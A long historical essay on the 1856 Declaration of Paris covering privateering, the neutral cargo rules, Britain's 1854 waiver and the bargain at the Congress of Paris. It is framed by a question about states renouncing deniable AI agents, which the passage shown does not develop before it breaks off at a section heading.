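# Why the 1856 Declaration of Paris abolished privateering, and whether its motives would lead states to renounce deniable AI agents

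## What privateering was and what the Declaration of Paris said

The Declaration of Paris, formally the Declaration Respecting Maritime Law, is a treaty on war at sea that seven governments signed on 16 April 1856. Its first article abolished privateering, the practice by which a government at war licensed private shipowners to capture enemy merchant ships for profit. Historians have attributed the ban to a British concession on neutral trade, a wish to disarm the United States, the growth of steam navies, and the trouble that privateers caused their sponsors. States can now use AI agents that act in their interest while the link to the state stays hidden or cannot be proved. Whether the motives of 1856 would lead states to give up such agents depends partly on which of these explanations is correct.

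The Declaration of Paris came at the end of the Crimean War, which began in October 1853 when the Ottoman Empire declared war on Russia. Britain, France and Sardinia fought on the Ottoman side. After signing the peace in Paris on 30 March 1856, the delegates stayed on and took up a much older dispute over what a state at war may take from merchants at sea. According to *Paris Declaration, 1856*, an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, Britain and France had already waived some of their rights of capture in 1854, and the belligerents had announced that they would license no privateers.

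### One capture, from commission to payout

A privateer needed a letter of marque, the government commission that made the ship lawful. Crawford (2011), in *The Privateering Debate in Revolutionary America*, traces these letters to medieval monarchs, who let merchants robbed by foreigners in peacetime recover their losses from ships of the offending kingdom. By the American War of Independence, governments issued them only in wartime. Each letter specified the captain, ship, crew size and armament, and the nation whose ships the holder could capture. Sailors also used "letter of marque" for an armed trading ship that captured other ships only when it happened to meet them. A privateer in the strict sense sailed in order to capture ships, and carried more guns and a larger crew.

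Before the ship sailed, the owners' agent wrote instructions for the master. These could set where to cruise, how long the voyage should last, how to record captures and which ports to send prizes to (Pride of Baltimore II, *Prizes, Profits and Risks*, 2017).

When a privateer stopped a merchant ship at sea, the privateer's officers went aboard to check the ship's papers for evidence of ownership. If they had good reason to think that the ship and cargo belonged to the enemy, they sent the ship into port under a prize master and a small crew. Nobody was supposed to "break bulk" (open or remove the cargo) on the way. The captors kept the ship's papers and cargo manifests safe because they would need them as evidence.

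The evidence went to a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful. The captor first published a "libel", a formal claim against the ship and cargo, in the newspapers. Ownership did not change until the court had ruled. Steigelman, in *The Promise and Perils of Prize Law*, notes that an enemy warship made an easy case. Most prizes were civilian vessels, some flying neutral flags, and the outcome could depend on where a ship had come from or was going. If the court found for the captors, the sheriff sold the ship and cargo. After court costs and port fees, the privateer's owners, officers and crew divided the proceeds by a formula they had all signed before the cruise.

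Privateering was a large business. Crawford estimates that more than 2,000 American vessels, and perhaps as many as 3,000, went privateering in the War of Independence. Estimates of the number of British ships they captured range from about 600 to 3,176, and the higher figure includes 893 that the British retook or ransomed. The low estimate is hard to believe, because the register at Lloyd's Coffee House in London already showed 733 ships lost to American privateers by February 1778, five years before the war ended.

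### Privateer, pirate and warship

Privateering was legally very different from piracy, though people have often called it licensed piracy, a description Crawford dismisses as a "piece of nonsense". A court could hang a pirate as an outlaw, whereas a captured privateersman had the same rights as any other prisoner of war. He could lose that protection by plundering on shore, treating prisoners cruelly, taking ships of a nation that his letter of marque did not name, or failing to bring a prize to trial. Breaking bulk, which meant removing cargo from a prize before its trial, counted only as theft.

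Naval and privateer crews both earned prize money, but warships and privateers differed in who controlled them. Nova Scotia Archives' *Prize money to be distributed* describes an 1813 newspaper notice for a Royal Navy capture, where the officers and men shared the proceeds after a court ruling and an auction, much as a privateer's crew would have done. In another article, Crawford quotes the definition that the Hague Peace Conference used in 1907, under which a warship has a government-commissioned commander who appears in the Navy List and a crew under regular naval discipline. A privateer belonged to its investors. Its captain held a commission for the ship but no naval rank, and its crew served under a private contract.

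Even so, the government stood openly behind the privateer. Issuing a letter of marque was an act of sovereignty, which posed a difficulty for the Massachusetts legislature in November 1775. It wanted privateers to cut off supplies to the British army in Boston, but it was not yet ready to claim independence. So it added a preamble that based the measure on the powers of self-defence in the colony's royal charter. John Adams, who favoured both, saw privateering as a step towards independence. The French jurists Pistoye and Duverdy put the state's responsibility just as strongly, in a passage collected in Piggott's *The Declaration of Paris 1856* (1919). They classed privateers as genuine war vessels manned by volunteers, whom the sovereign rewarded with their prizes. The owner of a captured ship could see from the privateer captain's papers which government had authorised the capture.

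### Neutrals, contraband and blockade

A belligerent is a state at war, and a neutral is a state that stays out of that war. Neutrals go on trading, often at a good profit, because merchants whose own navy cannot protect them move their goods into neutral ships. Dutch trade had shifted to neutral flags in this way by 1690. *From "hostile infection" to "free ship, free goods"* (Schnakenbourg, 2011) quotes a complaint in a French memorandum of that year that French privateers could find almost no ships under the Dutch flag, while the sea was covered with Danish, Swedish, Polish and Hamburg vessels.

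Belligerents claimed two powers over such ships that neutrals accepted in principle. The first was to seize contraband, meaning goods useful for war that were bound for the enemy. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1860 counted arms, ammunition, horses, ship timber and naval stores as contraband. Food was harder to classify, and whether an article was contraband could change from one war to the next. The second power was blockade, in which warships closed an enemy port or coast and had the right to capture any ship that tried to get through. A persistent complaint was the "paper blockade", which a government proclaimed without sending enough ships to enforce it.

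### Two rules about cargo

Most neutral trade was neither contraband nor bound for a blockaded port, and Britain and France had followed different rules about when it could be seized. The British rule went back to the *Consolato del Mare*, a fourteenth-century collection of Mediterranean sea law. Under it, a captor could take enemy goods out of a neutral ship but had to spare the ship and the rest of its cargo. Whether cargo could be seized depended on who owned it, so neutral goods were also safe aboard an enemy ship.

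French kings started from a harsher principle. Under ordinances of 1538, 1543 and 1584, any contact with enemy property made a ship and its whole cargo liable to seizure, a doctrine that lawyers called "hostile infection". The great naval ordinance of 1681 restated it, and Schnakenbourg describes how France then gradually relaxed it. A regulation of 1744 spared the neutral ship itself, and by 1778 France had accepted "free ships, free goods", the rule that a neutral flag protects enemy-owned cargo, except contraband. France acted largely out of self-interest, since it was the weaker power at sea and needed neutral carriers. Reciprocity also mattered. Louis XIV had told the Swedes in 1692 that he would accept the rule if England and the Dutch did the same, which he knew they would not.

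France, however, kept the other half of its doctrine: because a ship's flag determined whether its cargo could be seized, neutral goods on an enemy ship could be taken. Piggott, a British lawyer who thought the Declaration a blunder, records that France and Spain both seized neutral property on enemy ships. He also records that by 1856 Britain was the only power whose general law still allowed it to seize enemy property on neutral ships.

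A hypothetical case shows the difference. A neutral Danish merchant and an enemy merchant each divide their goods between a Danish ship and an enemy ship. The Dane sends porcelain, the enemy merchant sends cloth, and each ship also carries a crate of muskets for the enemy's army. A belligerent cruiser stops both ships.

| Property | British rule | French rule after 1778 | Declaration of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
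| The Danish ship | safe | safe | safe |
| Enemy cloth on the Danish ship | lost | safe | safe |
| Danish porcelain on the Danish ship | safe | safe | safe |
| The enemy ship | lost | lost | lost |
| Enemy cloth on the enemy ship | lost | lost | lost |
| Danish porcelain on the enemy ship | safe | lost | safe |
| Muskets on either ship | lost | lost | lost |

The Declaration combined the lenient halves of the two rules. Piggott objected that this was illogical, since if a neutral flag protects enemy goods, an enemy flag ought to condemn neutral ones. The combination suited neutral merchants, but an enemy merchant could still lose his ship and his goods aboard it, because the treaty let navies continue to capture private property at sea.

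### The text of 16 April 1856

The Declaration is very short. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, gives the full English text, which opens with a complaint about the "deplorable disputes" that uncertain law had caused between neutrals and belligerents. Four articles follow:

1. "Privateering is, and remains, abolished."
2. A neutral flag protects enemy goods, except contraband of war.
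3. Neutral goods, except contraband of war, are not liable to capture under an enemy flag.
4. A blockade binds neutrals only if it is effective, which means that the blockading force is strong enough really to prevent access to the enemy's coast.

The word "remains" fits because none of the belligerents had issued letters of marque in the war that had just ended. The article committed governments not to commission privateers, but it did not make privateersmen criminals. The delegates also did not define contraband or say how many ships make a blockade effective. That July, William Marcy, the American secretary of state, pointed out that nobody had disputed the principle of effective blockade for a long time, and that the real arguments had always been about the facts.

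Two delegates each from Austria, France, Great Britain, Prussia, Russia, Sardinia and Turkey signed the declaration. They also agreed, in the minutes of the same sitting, that no state that joined could make a later arrangement on neutral rights that left out any of the four principles. They promised to invite every absent government to join. Lemnitzer (2013), in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, calls the declaration the first multilateral law-making treaty, the kind of treaty that is now the main way states create international law.

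The final clause made the Declaration binding only between the powers that had joined it, so a member at war with a non-member could still license privateers. The cargo rules had a wider gap because any dispute over neutral trade involves three parties, the two belligerents and the neutral carrier. Piggott concluded that "free ships, free goods" applied fully only when all three had joined. On his reading, if Britain fought a non-member, it could still take that enemy's goods from the ships of a neutral member.

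The ban on privateering might also not have survived a war between members. In a parliamentary debate of 1862, Sir George Cornewall Lewis, a British minister, argued that war dissolves treaties between the states that fight it, so the Declaration would bind Britain towards neutrals but not towards its enemy. On that view, each side could have sent privateers against the other, and the first article would have had no effect. Piggott disliked the treaty but thought this view absurd, because a promise about conduct in war has no purpose unless it holds in war. His argument is the better one, though he conceded that only national honour would hold a state to such a promise.

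### How many states joined

Published totals for the number of parties differ. *Humanitarian Law*, an online list of treaties, gives 55, while lagen.nu gives 65 without explaining the figure. The documents that Piggott printed support a count of 50, made up of the seven signatories and 43 states that acceded later. A report by Count Walewski, the French foreign minister, names 38 of the 43. It is dated June 1856 but includes replies as late as Brazil's of March 1858. The other five are Switzerland, Uruguay (subject to a vote of its legislature), Japan in 1886, Spain in 1908 and Mexico in 1909.

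The remaining gap comes from doubtful cases. UK Parliament's *MODENA*, a page in the British treaty database, lists that Italian duchy as a party, but Piggott has no accession note from it. He lists Modena, New Granada (now Colombia and Panama) and Anhalt-Dessau only among the states that endorsed a separate proposal on mediation, so either he missed their accession notes or later compilers merged two lists. The longer lists also include Bulgaria, which did not exist as a state in 1856. Honduras, Salvador, Siam and the Sandwich Islands (Hawaii) accepted some or all of the principles through treaties with France or Italy, so a compiler using a loose definition could add them as well. The best total is 55, including the signatories, and no obvious way of counting produces 65.

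Either way, the number slightly overstates the treaty's support. Of Walewski's 38 adherents, 21 were German and four Italian, and nearly all of these had become part of the new Germany or Italy by 1871. Parma, which UK Parliament's *PARMA* records as acceding on 20 August 1856, lost its independence a few years later. Baden and Switzerland had no coast. States like these lost nothing by giving up privateering, and the cargo rules protected their merchants.

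The countries that refused to join had more to lose. Spain and Mexico told the French government that they accepted the other three principles but not the abolition of privateering. Because states had to accept all four together, neither joined at first. Spain gave its "entire and definitive adhesion" on 18 January 1908 (FCDO, *Accession of Spain to the Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, 1908), and Mexico followed on 13 February 1909, according to a companion FCDO document. The United States, which wanted private property safe from navies as well as from privateers, never joined.

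## Why Britain stopped seizing enemy goods on neutral ships in 1854

Britain stopped seizing enemy goods on neutral ships in March 1854, two years before the Congress of Paris. At first it did so only for the war with Russia, under a declaration its ministers had worked out with France in the last weeks of peace. The permanent exchange of 1856 grew out of this wartime measure.

For about a century, British governments had defended seizing enemy goods on neutral ships. A speaker in the House of Lords in May 1856 dated the dispute to 1752, when Prussia objected to paying a debt to England because, it argued, the British had unlawfully confiscated Prussian ships (Hansard, *International Maritime Law*). The Baltic neutrals formed leagues called the Armed Neutralities in 1780 and 1800 to protect enemy goods under their flags. Admiral Nelson called that idea "monstrous" in the Lords in 1800, according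 to a document published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. George Canning, foreign secretary in the 1820s, wrote that England "had braved confederacies and sustained wars rather than give up this principle".

### The Swedish and Danish notes

On 2 January 1854 Sweden and Denmark sent identical notes to the powers that seemed likely to fight. Russia and Turkey were already at war, and Britain and France joined almost three months later. In the notes, which Piggott prints, both kings promised to help neither side. They would admit warships and merchant ships to most of their ports and let them buy any supplies except contraband, but would exclude privateers and admit prizes only if a ship was in distress. In return they expected "all security and all facilities" for their own ships and cargoes in trade with the countries at war, subject to the usual rules on effective blockades.

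A Swedish ship could hardly enjoy full security if a British cruiser could take Russian goods out of it, though the notes do not use the phrase "free ships, free goods". Two weeks earlier Baron Stjerneld, the Swedish foreign minister, had asked the British minister in Stockholm about such seizures. He predicted that if England refused to let the neutral flag protect cargo, it would be at war with the United States within six months.

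Lord Clarendon, the British foreign secretary, answered on 20 January that his government had learned of the two countries' policy with "satisfaction" and would support their neutral position. Piggott reads too much into this reply by treating it as the moment Clarendon accepted the neutral rule. Lord Cranworth, the lord chancellor, whom Clarendon consulted, wrote mostly about the ports and whether Britain could treat coal as contraband. When a peer asked about the notes on 10 February, Clarendon spoke of strict neutrality and a list of closed harbours. The Swedes did not think they had won the point either, since later that month they told the British minister they would not press for an explicit answer. Clarendon had avoided the question, but he had made a later refusal more awkward by welcoming the notes without reservation.

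### One rule for two fleets

France raised the same question in a form he could not avoid. British and French squadrons were together in the Black Sea by early January, but British captains still decided whether to seize a cargo by who owned it, while French captains went by the ship's flag. Neutral merchants would have had good reason to complain, because the safety of their cargo would have depended on which ally stopped the ship.

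Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, the French foreign minister, discussed the problem with Lord Cowley, the British ambassador in Paris, from the first days of January. Piggott's account of these talks relies on a memoir Drouyn published in 1868. Drouyn proposed that, for the length of the war, each country stop using any power of capture that the other considered illegal. Neither would have to admit that its law was wrong. He argued that a government can leave a right unused without renouncing it, but contradicts itself if it exercises a power it has always called illegal. By this reasoning, France could not join in seizing enemy goods on neutral ships, and Britain could not join in confiscating neutral goods on enemy ships, so the two countries could share only a rule that was lenient on both points.

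The combination that Piggott found illogical in the 1856 treaty came from this reasoning. It limited the two navies to captures that both governments thought lawful, without relying on any principle about what a flag ought to protect.

Drouyn also had political reasons. He hoped that friendly neutrals might later join the war, and he feared that the old British practice would drive Sweden and Denmark towards Russia, as it had in the time of the Armed Neutralities. He recalled that the British recognised the strength of this argument but felt unable to abandon their ancient maritime law in front of the British public.

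The British had instead proposed that the maritime powers agree to suppress privateering and treat anyone who carried a letter of marque as a pirate. By Drouyn's account, they wanted to keep American seamen from serving Russia, which did try to recruit privateers in the United States. France replied that privateering should end, but that other parts of the law of the sea should be improved at the same time. The proposal lapsed, but the French reply had already linked the two issues on which the powers would trade concessions in 1856.

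### The Riga despatch

While these talks went on, a British merchant at Riga, then a Russian port, told the consul that he meant to stay and asked whether he could safely export Russian goods. Clarendon consulted the government's lawyers and replied on 16 February in a despatch that Hansard's *Law of Prize British Goods in Neutrals* contains in full. He explained that a belligerent could treat anyone, including its own subjects, as an enemy if they lived or kept a business in an enemy country. The merchant's goods would therefore be lawful prize, even if he had bought them before the war, was sending them to England and had loaded them on a neutral ship.

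Less than four weeks after Clarendon welcomed the Scandinavian notes, a Danish shipowner who loaded flax at Riga for a British resident had to expect a British cruiser to seize the cargo.

The despatch alarmed merchants because the trade was large and they had paid for most of it in advance. Speakers in later debates, whose figures Piggott collects, put Russia's trade with Britain at £13 million a year, ten times its trade with any other country. Flax and tallow made up most of it. Because British buyers paid cash, Russians owned no more than about 15 per cent of the goods in transit. Even if all £13 million had been cargo for Britain, the Russian share would have been less than £2 million a year, so strict enforcement would have hurt British traders far more than Russian ones.

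Lord Clanricarde argued the merchants' case in the Lords on 17 March. According to Hansard, he accepted that Clarendon had stated the law correctly. But he said the merchants paid each autumn so that Russian producers could bring their goods to the coast over the winter, and that by spring the goods were as British as anything in a warehouse on the Thames. The tsar had promised the British merchants of St Petersburg that their persons and property would be safe, while their own government was now threatening to take their cargoes.

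Clanricarde also doubted that seizures would stop the trade. Prussia had abolished its duties on goods arriving by land, and Russian produce could cross the border and leave from Prussian ports. According to Hansard, an MP named Mitchell had told the Commons four days earlier that many merchants were already preparing to send goods that way.

The Board of Trade added to the confusion. It told a London firm, Martin, Levin & Adler, that British merchants could import Russian goods if they had bought them from neutrals in a neutral port. The firm pointed out that a neutral could buy goods in Russia and sell them in London, while a British merchant who bought there himself would lose his cargo. The firm could not believe the government intended this, but the Board only repeated the rule in its reply.

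### American ships and the free-trade case

Thomas Milner Gibson, a free-trade MP, had asked the government on 27 February whether free ships were to make free goods, meaning that a neutral flag would protect enemy cargo (Hansard has the question). On 13 March he attacked the Riga despatch in the Commons. He said that if the navy acted on it, British officers would board every American merchant ship and "rummage" through its cargo for any bale in which a Russian had an interest. He warned that this could bring Britain into collision with the United States (Hansard reports the speech).

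The danger came from searching neutral ships. A naval officer looking for arms bound for Russia could often identify them from the cargo and the ship's destination. To find enemy property, he had to establish who owned each consignment of ordinary goods, which meant more searches and longer delays. James Buchanan, the American minister in London, told Clarendon in February that his government favoured "free ships, free goods" because it would give belligerents fewer occasions to search.

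On 17 March Milner Gibson moved that British cruisers should leave neutral ships alone unless they carried contraband, and that Britain should make treaties on the same principle with the United States and other countries. According to a contemporary summary on Dickens Journals Online, he argued that countries could now fight with less disruption to trade and less destruction of private property than in earlier wars. Crawford traces an American version of this older idea to Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson, who held that merchants serve mankind by exchanging useful goods, so navies should leave them in peace. Their proposal went further than Milner Gibson's motion because it would also have protected merchants who sailed under an enemy flag.

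Milner Gibson also argued, more practically, that searching neutral ships for Russian-owned produce would achieve almost nothing in this war, because Russians owned little of the Russian produce at sea. John Bright, the best-known opponent of the war, added that British commerce would fall behind that of the United States, and that keeping the old law would make war with the Americans inevitable. The traditional answer came from Lord Stowell, the leading British prize judge of the Napoleonic Wars, who had denied that there could be "a war for arms and a peace for commerce". His objection was strong in a long war against a power that depended on seaborne trade, but much weaker against Russia, which could export by land and whose customers had already paid.

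The debate of 17 March cannot have caused the change of policy, because Cowley had given the French a draft that accepted "free ships, free goods" on 14 March. Milner Gibson's earlier questions may have hurried ministers. The evidence for American influence is better. Clarendon read the draft to Buchanan on 16 March and told him that their earlier conversation "had much influence" on the Cabinet. Clarendon had an obvious motive to flatter Buchanan, but he was also keeping the Americans better informed than Parliament.

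### The Rule of 1756

The British draft of 14 March contained most of the final terms. It protected enemy goods on neutral ships and neutral goods on enemy ships. Britain would issue no letters of marque and would treat any British subject who accepted one as a pirate. The draft also included a clause that nearly prevented an agreement.

The clause restated the Rule of 1756, which British prize courts had applied since the Seven Years' War. The rule barred neutrals from taking up in wartime a trade that the enemy had closed to foreigners in peacetime. It applied mainly to trade with the enemy's colonies and to coastal trade between its ports. If Russia normally reserved its coastal trade for Russian ships, a British cruiser could seize a Swedish ship carrying grain between Russian ports, because the ship would be helping Russia escape the effects of the war.

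Drouyn set out his objections in a despatch of 24 March, which Piggott prints in French. France had always supported neutrals against the rule and had signed treaties that rejected it. The rule was also unequal, because it could never hurt Britain, which had opened its coasting and colonial trades to foreign ships, but could hurt France, which still reserved those trades for its own ships. It was also of little use in this war, because the allied fleets could blockade Russia's few Baltic ports and already controlled the Black Sea. That left Russian America, where the rule would mainly have affected ships from the United States and risked a serious quarrel over very little trade.

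Piggott blames the clause on the government's lawyers, which is plausible, although their advice has not survived. Ministers kept the clause until the last moment. On the evening of Sunday 26 March the Foreign Office telegraphed Cowley that it had made changes France would like, "though we cannot abandon our principle". On 28 March Cowley was still telling Drouyn that the Cabinet had adopted the clause. The Cabinet then met again and, after a long discussion, removed it.

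British merchants knew even less about what to expect. According to a Commons question of 30 March, partly recorded in Hansard, the Foreign Office had sent traders with Russia a letter dated 25 March that still asserted the old rights over neutral vessels.

### The declaration and what each ally gave up

Queen Victoria's declaration appeared on 28 March, immediately before Britain declared war. She waived "for the present" her right to seize enemy property on neutral ships, and neutral property on enemy ships would also be safe. She kept the right to seize contraband, to stop neutrals from carrying enemy despatches and to enforce effective blockades. According to the copy in the US Congressional Serial Set, she also had no "present intention" of issuing letters of marque, which authorised privateers, because she wished to restrict the war to "the regularly organized forces of the country".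 The French emperor approved an identical declaration the next day.

Each ally gave up the part of its law that the other rejected. Britain could no longer take Russian goods out of neutral ships, and France could no longer confiscate neutral goods on Russian ships. Drouyn worried that Russian owners might pass their cargoes off as neutral property and that French sailors would lose prize money to which the law entitled them. France also made an awkward concession in the wording. Because the two declarations were identical, the emperor described the seizure of enemy goods on neutral ships as his right under the law of nations, although French governments had long denied that this right existed.

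In principle, Britain gave up more. As the strongest naval power, it could drive enemy merchant ships off the sea, and the old rule let it seize enemy goods that were then shipped on neutral vessels. In 1854, however, Britain lost little, because so little of the cargo belonged to Russians and the navy could still blockade Russian ports.

An Order in Council of 15 April, a government order made in the Queen's name, put the declaration into effect. Its text is in the Gazette, the government's official journal. Neutral ships could now bring any goods into British ports, whoever owned them, and could carry anything except contraband from Britain to any port that was not under blockade. British subjects could trade with Russian ports on the same terms, but no British ship could enter one. The Riga merchant could therefore send his flax home in a Danish ship, and British shipowners lost the business.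 The order also suspended the Rule of 1756 by opening every unblockaded port to neutrals. William Marcy's protest against the rule, written in Washington on 13 April, could not have reached London in time to affect the decision.

### Whether Clarendon meant the waiver to last

The waiver was officially temporary. The Queen gave up the right only "for the present", and Drouyn had designed the arrangement so that both countries could keep their principles. Even Milner Gibson assured the Commons that Britain would surrender nothing and could resume its old rights whenever it saw fit. In July an MP named Phillimore asked the Commons to declare that a relaxation might be justifiable in this war, but that permanently giving up the right would be inconsistent with the country's security and honour (his motion was reported in full in a newspaper digitised by the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition).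 The motion suggests that not everyone trusted ministers to take the right back.

Clarendon wanted something more permanent. On 2 March, almost four weeks before the declaration, he wrote to his friend Lord Shaftesbury that he hoped "shortly to settle some change in international law". He saw no more reason to license robbery at sea than on land. As well as ending privateering, he wanted to bring Britain's treatment of neutral flags closer to what other maritime nations wanted, but he was not ready to say so in public. Four days later Cowley suggested that the two governments might try to settle neutral rights "for ever". In the Lords on 17 March Clarendon promised "an example of liberality" on neutral rights and letters of marque, but did not say that it would end with the war.

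The letter to Shaftesbury is the best evidence of what Clarendon wanted, since he had no reason to mislead a friend who agreed with him, but it cannot show that his colleagues wanted the same. The Cabinet fought for the Rule of 1756 until the last day and approved wording that allowed Britain to resume its old practice, so Clarendon obtained a suspension in 1854 rather than the permanent change he wanted. The Spectator's *The Declaration of Paris* (1919), a review of Piggott's book, claims that Clarendon "did very much what he pleased" and secretly abandoned British policy, but it leaves out the pressure from France and the merchants and the Cabinet's changes to the text.

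The suspension still made a permanent concession much easier, because when the delegates met in Paris, Clarendon could offer to give up a right that Britain had already stopped using. By 1856 Britain had fought a war under the new rule, and returning to the old one would have revived its quarrels with the neutrals and with France. Drouyn claimed afterwards that merchants in both countries were pleased with the results. In April 1854 Marcy had welcomed the declaration and proposed that the powers adopt "free ships, free goods" for all future wars.

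These reasons do not explain why the powers banned privateering for good. In 1854 Britain and France, whose navies already controlled the sea, said only that they did not presently intend to issue letters of marque. Their statement did not bind any other country, including Russia, and either ally could have issued letters of marque in its next war. The new cargo rules did not require a ban, because privateers, like warships, could leave enemy goods on neutral ships alone. Clarendon's dislike of privateering helps to explain why Britain raised the subject, but a permanent ban also needed the consent of countries that had not yet given anything up.

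## The exchange made at the Congress of Paris in April 1856

Britain obtained a permanent ban on privateering by offering to make its wartime concession on neutral cargo permanent too. The Congress of Paris settled the exchange between 8 and 16 April 1856, after the delegates had signed the peace treaty. On 4 April they had agreed to lift the blockades and return ships captured since the signing, and on 8 April they ended the other wartime limits on trade.

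### Walewski's proposal and Clarendon's condition

Count Walewski, the French foreign minister, presided over the congress. Piggott prints its protocols, or official minutes, in French, and The Spectator published an English version of the 8 April sitting on 3 May 1856. At that sitting, Walewski raised subjects that had little to do with the war, including the foreign troops in the Papal States and the Belgian newspapers that advocated the murder of Napoleon III. He then proposed that the congress finish its work with a declaration on maritime law. He said that the Congress of Westphalia had established liberty of conscience, that the Congress of Vienna had condemned the slave trade and opened rivers to shipping, and that the Congress of Paris could give neutrals a uniform law for wartime. He listed the four principles that became the declaration's articles, beginning with the abolition of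 privateering.

Clarendon replied that Britain had given up, for the war, principles that it had "invariably maintained" until then. It was ready to give them up permanently if the powers also abolished privateering for ever. He called privateering "an organized and legal piracy". He added that the declaration should bind its members only towards one another, so that a government that stayed out could not claim its benefits.

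Clarendon asked for something that was already first on Walewski's list, which suggests that the two governments had agreed on the exchange beforehand. Their ministers had linked the two subjects in 1854. According to Hansard, the attorney general told the Commons in 1898 that the government had received the draft on 7 April 1856, the day before Walewski spoke. The Queen approved it in writing on the 8th. Lord Hardwicke, an opposition peer, complained that Clarendon had given way "the instant" the French suggested the measure, but if these dates are right, the British had seen it before the sitting began.

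The other delegates were less prepared. Baron Manteuffel of Prussia had no instructions, but said that Prussia had always professed these principles and that he could sign. Count Buol of Austria approved of the proposal's spirit and offered to ask his emperor for orders. Count Orlov, the chief Russian delegate, said he had authority only to make peace, though his colleague Baron Brunnow promised to consult St Petersburg.

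### What London approved

Clarendon still had to satisfy his own government about the wording. In a letter of 11 April, included in the papers of Clarendon and Palmerston, he asked Walewski to send him the form of declaration before seven that evening so that he could forward it to Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, who was "naturally anxious about the redaction", meaning the drafting. Clarendon wrote that the British entirely agreed with the proposal but had to be careful about words because all the English lawyers opposed the principle. Any draft the Queen had approved three days earlier was probably an outline.

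Palmerston's government answered with a despatch dated 13 April, which later governments refused to publish. In 1875 a minister declined to produce Clarendon's instructions because they were "of a very confidential character" (Hansard 1875). In 1885 an MP named M'Coan asked for the despatch of 13 April and another of 18 April. He said both approved a signature that Clarendon had given without authority (Hansard 1885). The first could not have done so, because Clarendon did not sign until 16 April. In 1900 another MP, Gibson Bowles, asked what had changed in the draft after 8 April. The minister would say only that the version submitted to the Queen was "substantially, and in its material points, identical" with the final one (Hansard 1900).

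The protocols show some of the changes. On 8 April Walewski had said only that blockades must be effective. The text the congress adopted on the 14th defined "effective", said that the declaration would bind only its members, and promised to invite the absent states to join. Walewski's "abolition of privateering" became a statement that privateering "is, and remains, abolished". Clarendon had asked in open session for the limit to members, so that change certainly came from the British side. Because the government kept the despatch secret, nobody could tell from the published record which other changes Palmerston had demanded.

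The secrecy encouraged a belief that Clarendon had acted almost alone. In a December 1861 newspaper article, *The Washington Cabinet and the Western Powers*, Marx wrote that Clarendon's "sole authority" was a private letter from Palmerston, and that Clarendon had admitted this in the Lords. John Stuart Mill, the philosopher and Liberal MP, repeated the story about the letter in 1867. But in the Lords debate of 22 May 1856, Clarendon said that he and Lord Cowley, the other British delegate, had signed with the government's consent, and the attorney general's dates support him.

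On the day of the signing, Walewski proposed a side agreement that the four principles could not be separated. The best argument that Clarendon exceeded his authority concerns this agreement. Bowles asked in 1900 whether the Queen had ever approved it, and the minister gave no direct answer.

### Russia's reservation

When the congress met again on 14 April, Buol announced that Austria would sign. Orlov said the same for Russia, with the reservation that his court could not undertake to maintain or defend the abolition of privateering against powers that chose not to accept it.

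Russia promised not to license privateers against other members, but would not help impose the ban on anyone else. Under Britain's 1854 proposal to treat privateersmen as pirates, a Russian warship might have had to seize a privateer that a non-member had lawfully commissioned. Orlov's reservation ruled this out, and nobody objected. The ban became a promise between members, with no means of enforcement against outsiders.

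Prussia, Sardinia and Turkey then agreed, and the congress adopted the text. At the same sitting Clarendon proposed that states with a serious quarrel should seek the help of a friendly power before going to war. Buol refused any absolute commitment, and the delegates approved the idea only as a wish, after Walewski assured them that it created no obligation. The delegates were much more willing to make binding commitments on maritime law, where each could see exactly what it was giving up.

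### The all-or-nothing rule

The delegates signed the declaration on 16 April. Walewski then proposed the side agreement that bound members to keep the four principles together in any later arrangement on neutral rights. Orlov and Brunnow asked the congress to confirm that this would not affect existing treaties, and it did.

Russia's one obvious treaty to protect was its 1854 convention with the United States on the rights of neutrals at sea. The Kingdom of the Two Sicilies signed another with the United States in 1855. That second convention, which Piggott prints, contained both of the declaration's cargo rules and an invitation to other nations to accept them, but nothing about privateering. Peru signed a very similar convention with the United States in July 1856, before its name appeared on Walewski's list of states that had joined the declaration.

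Conventions like these offered neutrals what they wanted from the Declaration of Paris without requiring them to give up privateers. If enough states had signed them, the cargo rules would have become general law and Britain would have received nothing in return. The all-or-nothing rule barred members from signing such conventions, which made it harder for an outsider such as the United States to obtain the benefits one treaty at a time. Bavaria repeated the promise to follow this rule in its note of accession.

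The exchange also bound Britain, which could not later withdraw from the rule on neutral ships and expect the other parties to keep observing the ban on privateers. Lord Stanley, foreign secretary in 1867, told the Commons that if one part of the declaration went, "the whole of it disappears".

### What the other signatories gained

France gained the most, because Britain had permanently accepted that a neutral flag protects enemy goods. In a war with Britain, France could expect to lose the use of its merchant fleet, but neutral ships could carry its trade while its merchant seamen served in the navy. Hardwicke said France had already done something similar against Russia, drawing sailors out of merchant ships and using neutral carriers.

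France also gave up more than the other continental powers. It renounced its old claim to seize neutral goods on enemy ships, and it renounced privateering, which its shipowners had long used against British and Dutch trade. But by 1856 it had a navy that the Duke of Argyll, a member of Palmerston's cabinet, called "most formidable", so it depended on privateers less than a weak naval power would.

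Russia lost the war but gained a rule it had sought since Catherine II formed the first Armed Neutrality in 1780. Marx thought this was the strangest feature of the settlement. Russia exported much of its produce in foreign ships, and the new rule protected that produce in any war with another signatory, unless it was contraband or the ship was breaking a blockade. Russia gave up little by accepting the ban on privateering, since its attempt to recruit American privateers had failed. Orlov's reservation also kept Russia from having to quarrel with the Americans over enforcement.

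Prussia had profited from the war as a neutral carrier. Lord Derby, the Conservative opposition leader, said that Prussia "jumped at" the proposal. Austria had supported the Armed Neutrality of 1780, and Buol spoke only of the declaration's "salutary influence". Neither country had a large navy, and both could expect to be neutral in most wars at sea. The cargo rules would benefit them in each of those wars, whereas the right to license privateers was useful only when they were fighting.

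The protocols do not record why Sardinia and Turkey signed. Both had fought beside Britain and France and had little cause to oppose their allies over maritime law. The peace treaty had just admitted Turkey to the "public law and system" of Europe, and signing a general statement of that law confirmed its new standing. Count Cavour, the Sardinian delegate, was using the congress to win British and French support against the Austrian troops in Italy. These motives are inferences from the two governments' actions at the time, but they are more plausible than a strong interest in prize law.

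Most of these states lost little by accepting the ban because they did not expect to need privateers soon. Still, as Stanley pointed out in 1867, privateering was the only naval weapon available to a country without a navy. He said the minor states that joined had given it up on the understanding that Britain would keep its side of the exchange.

### The old right against Russia and France

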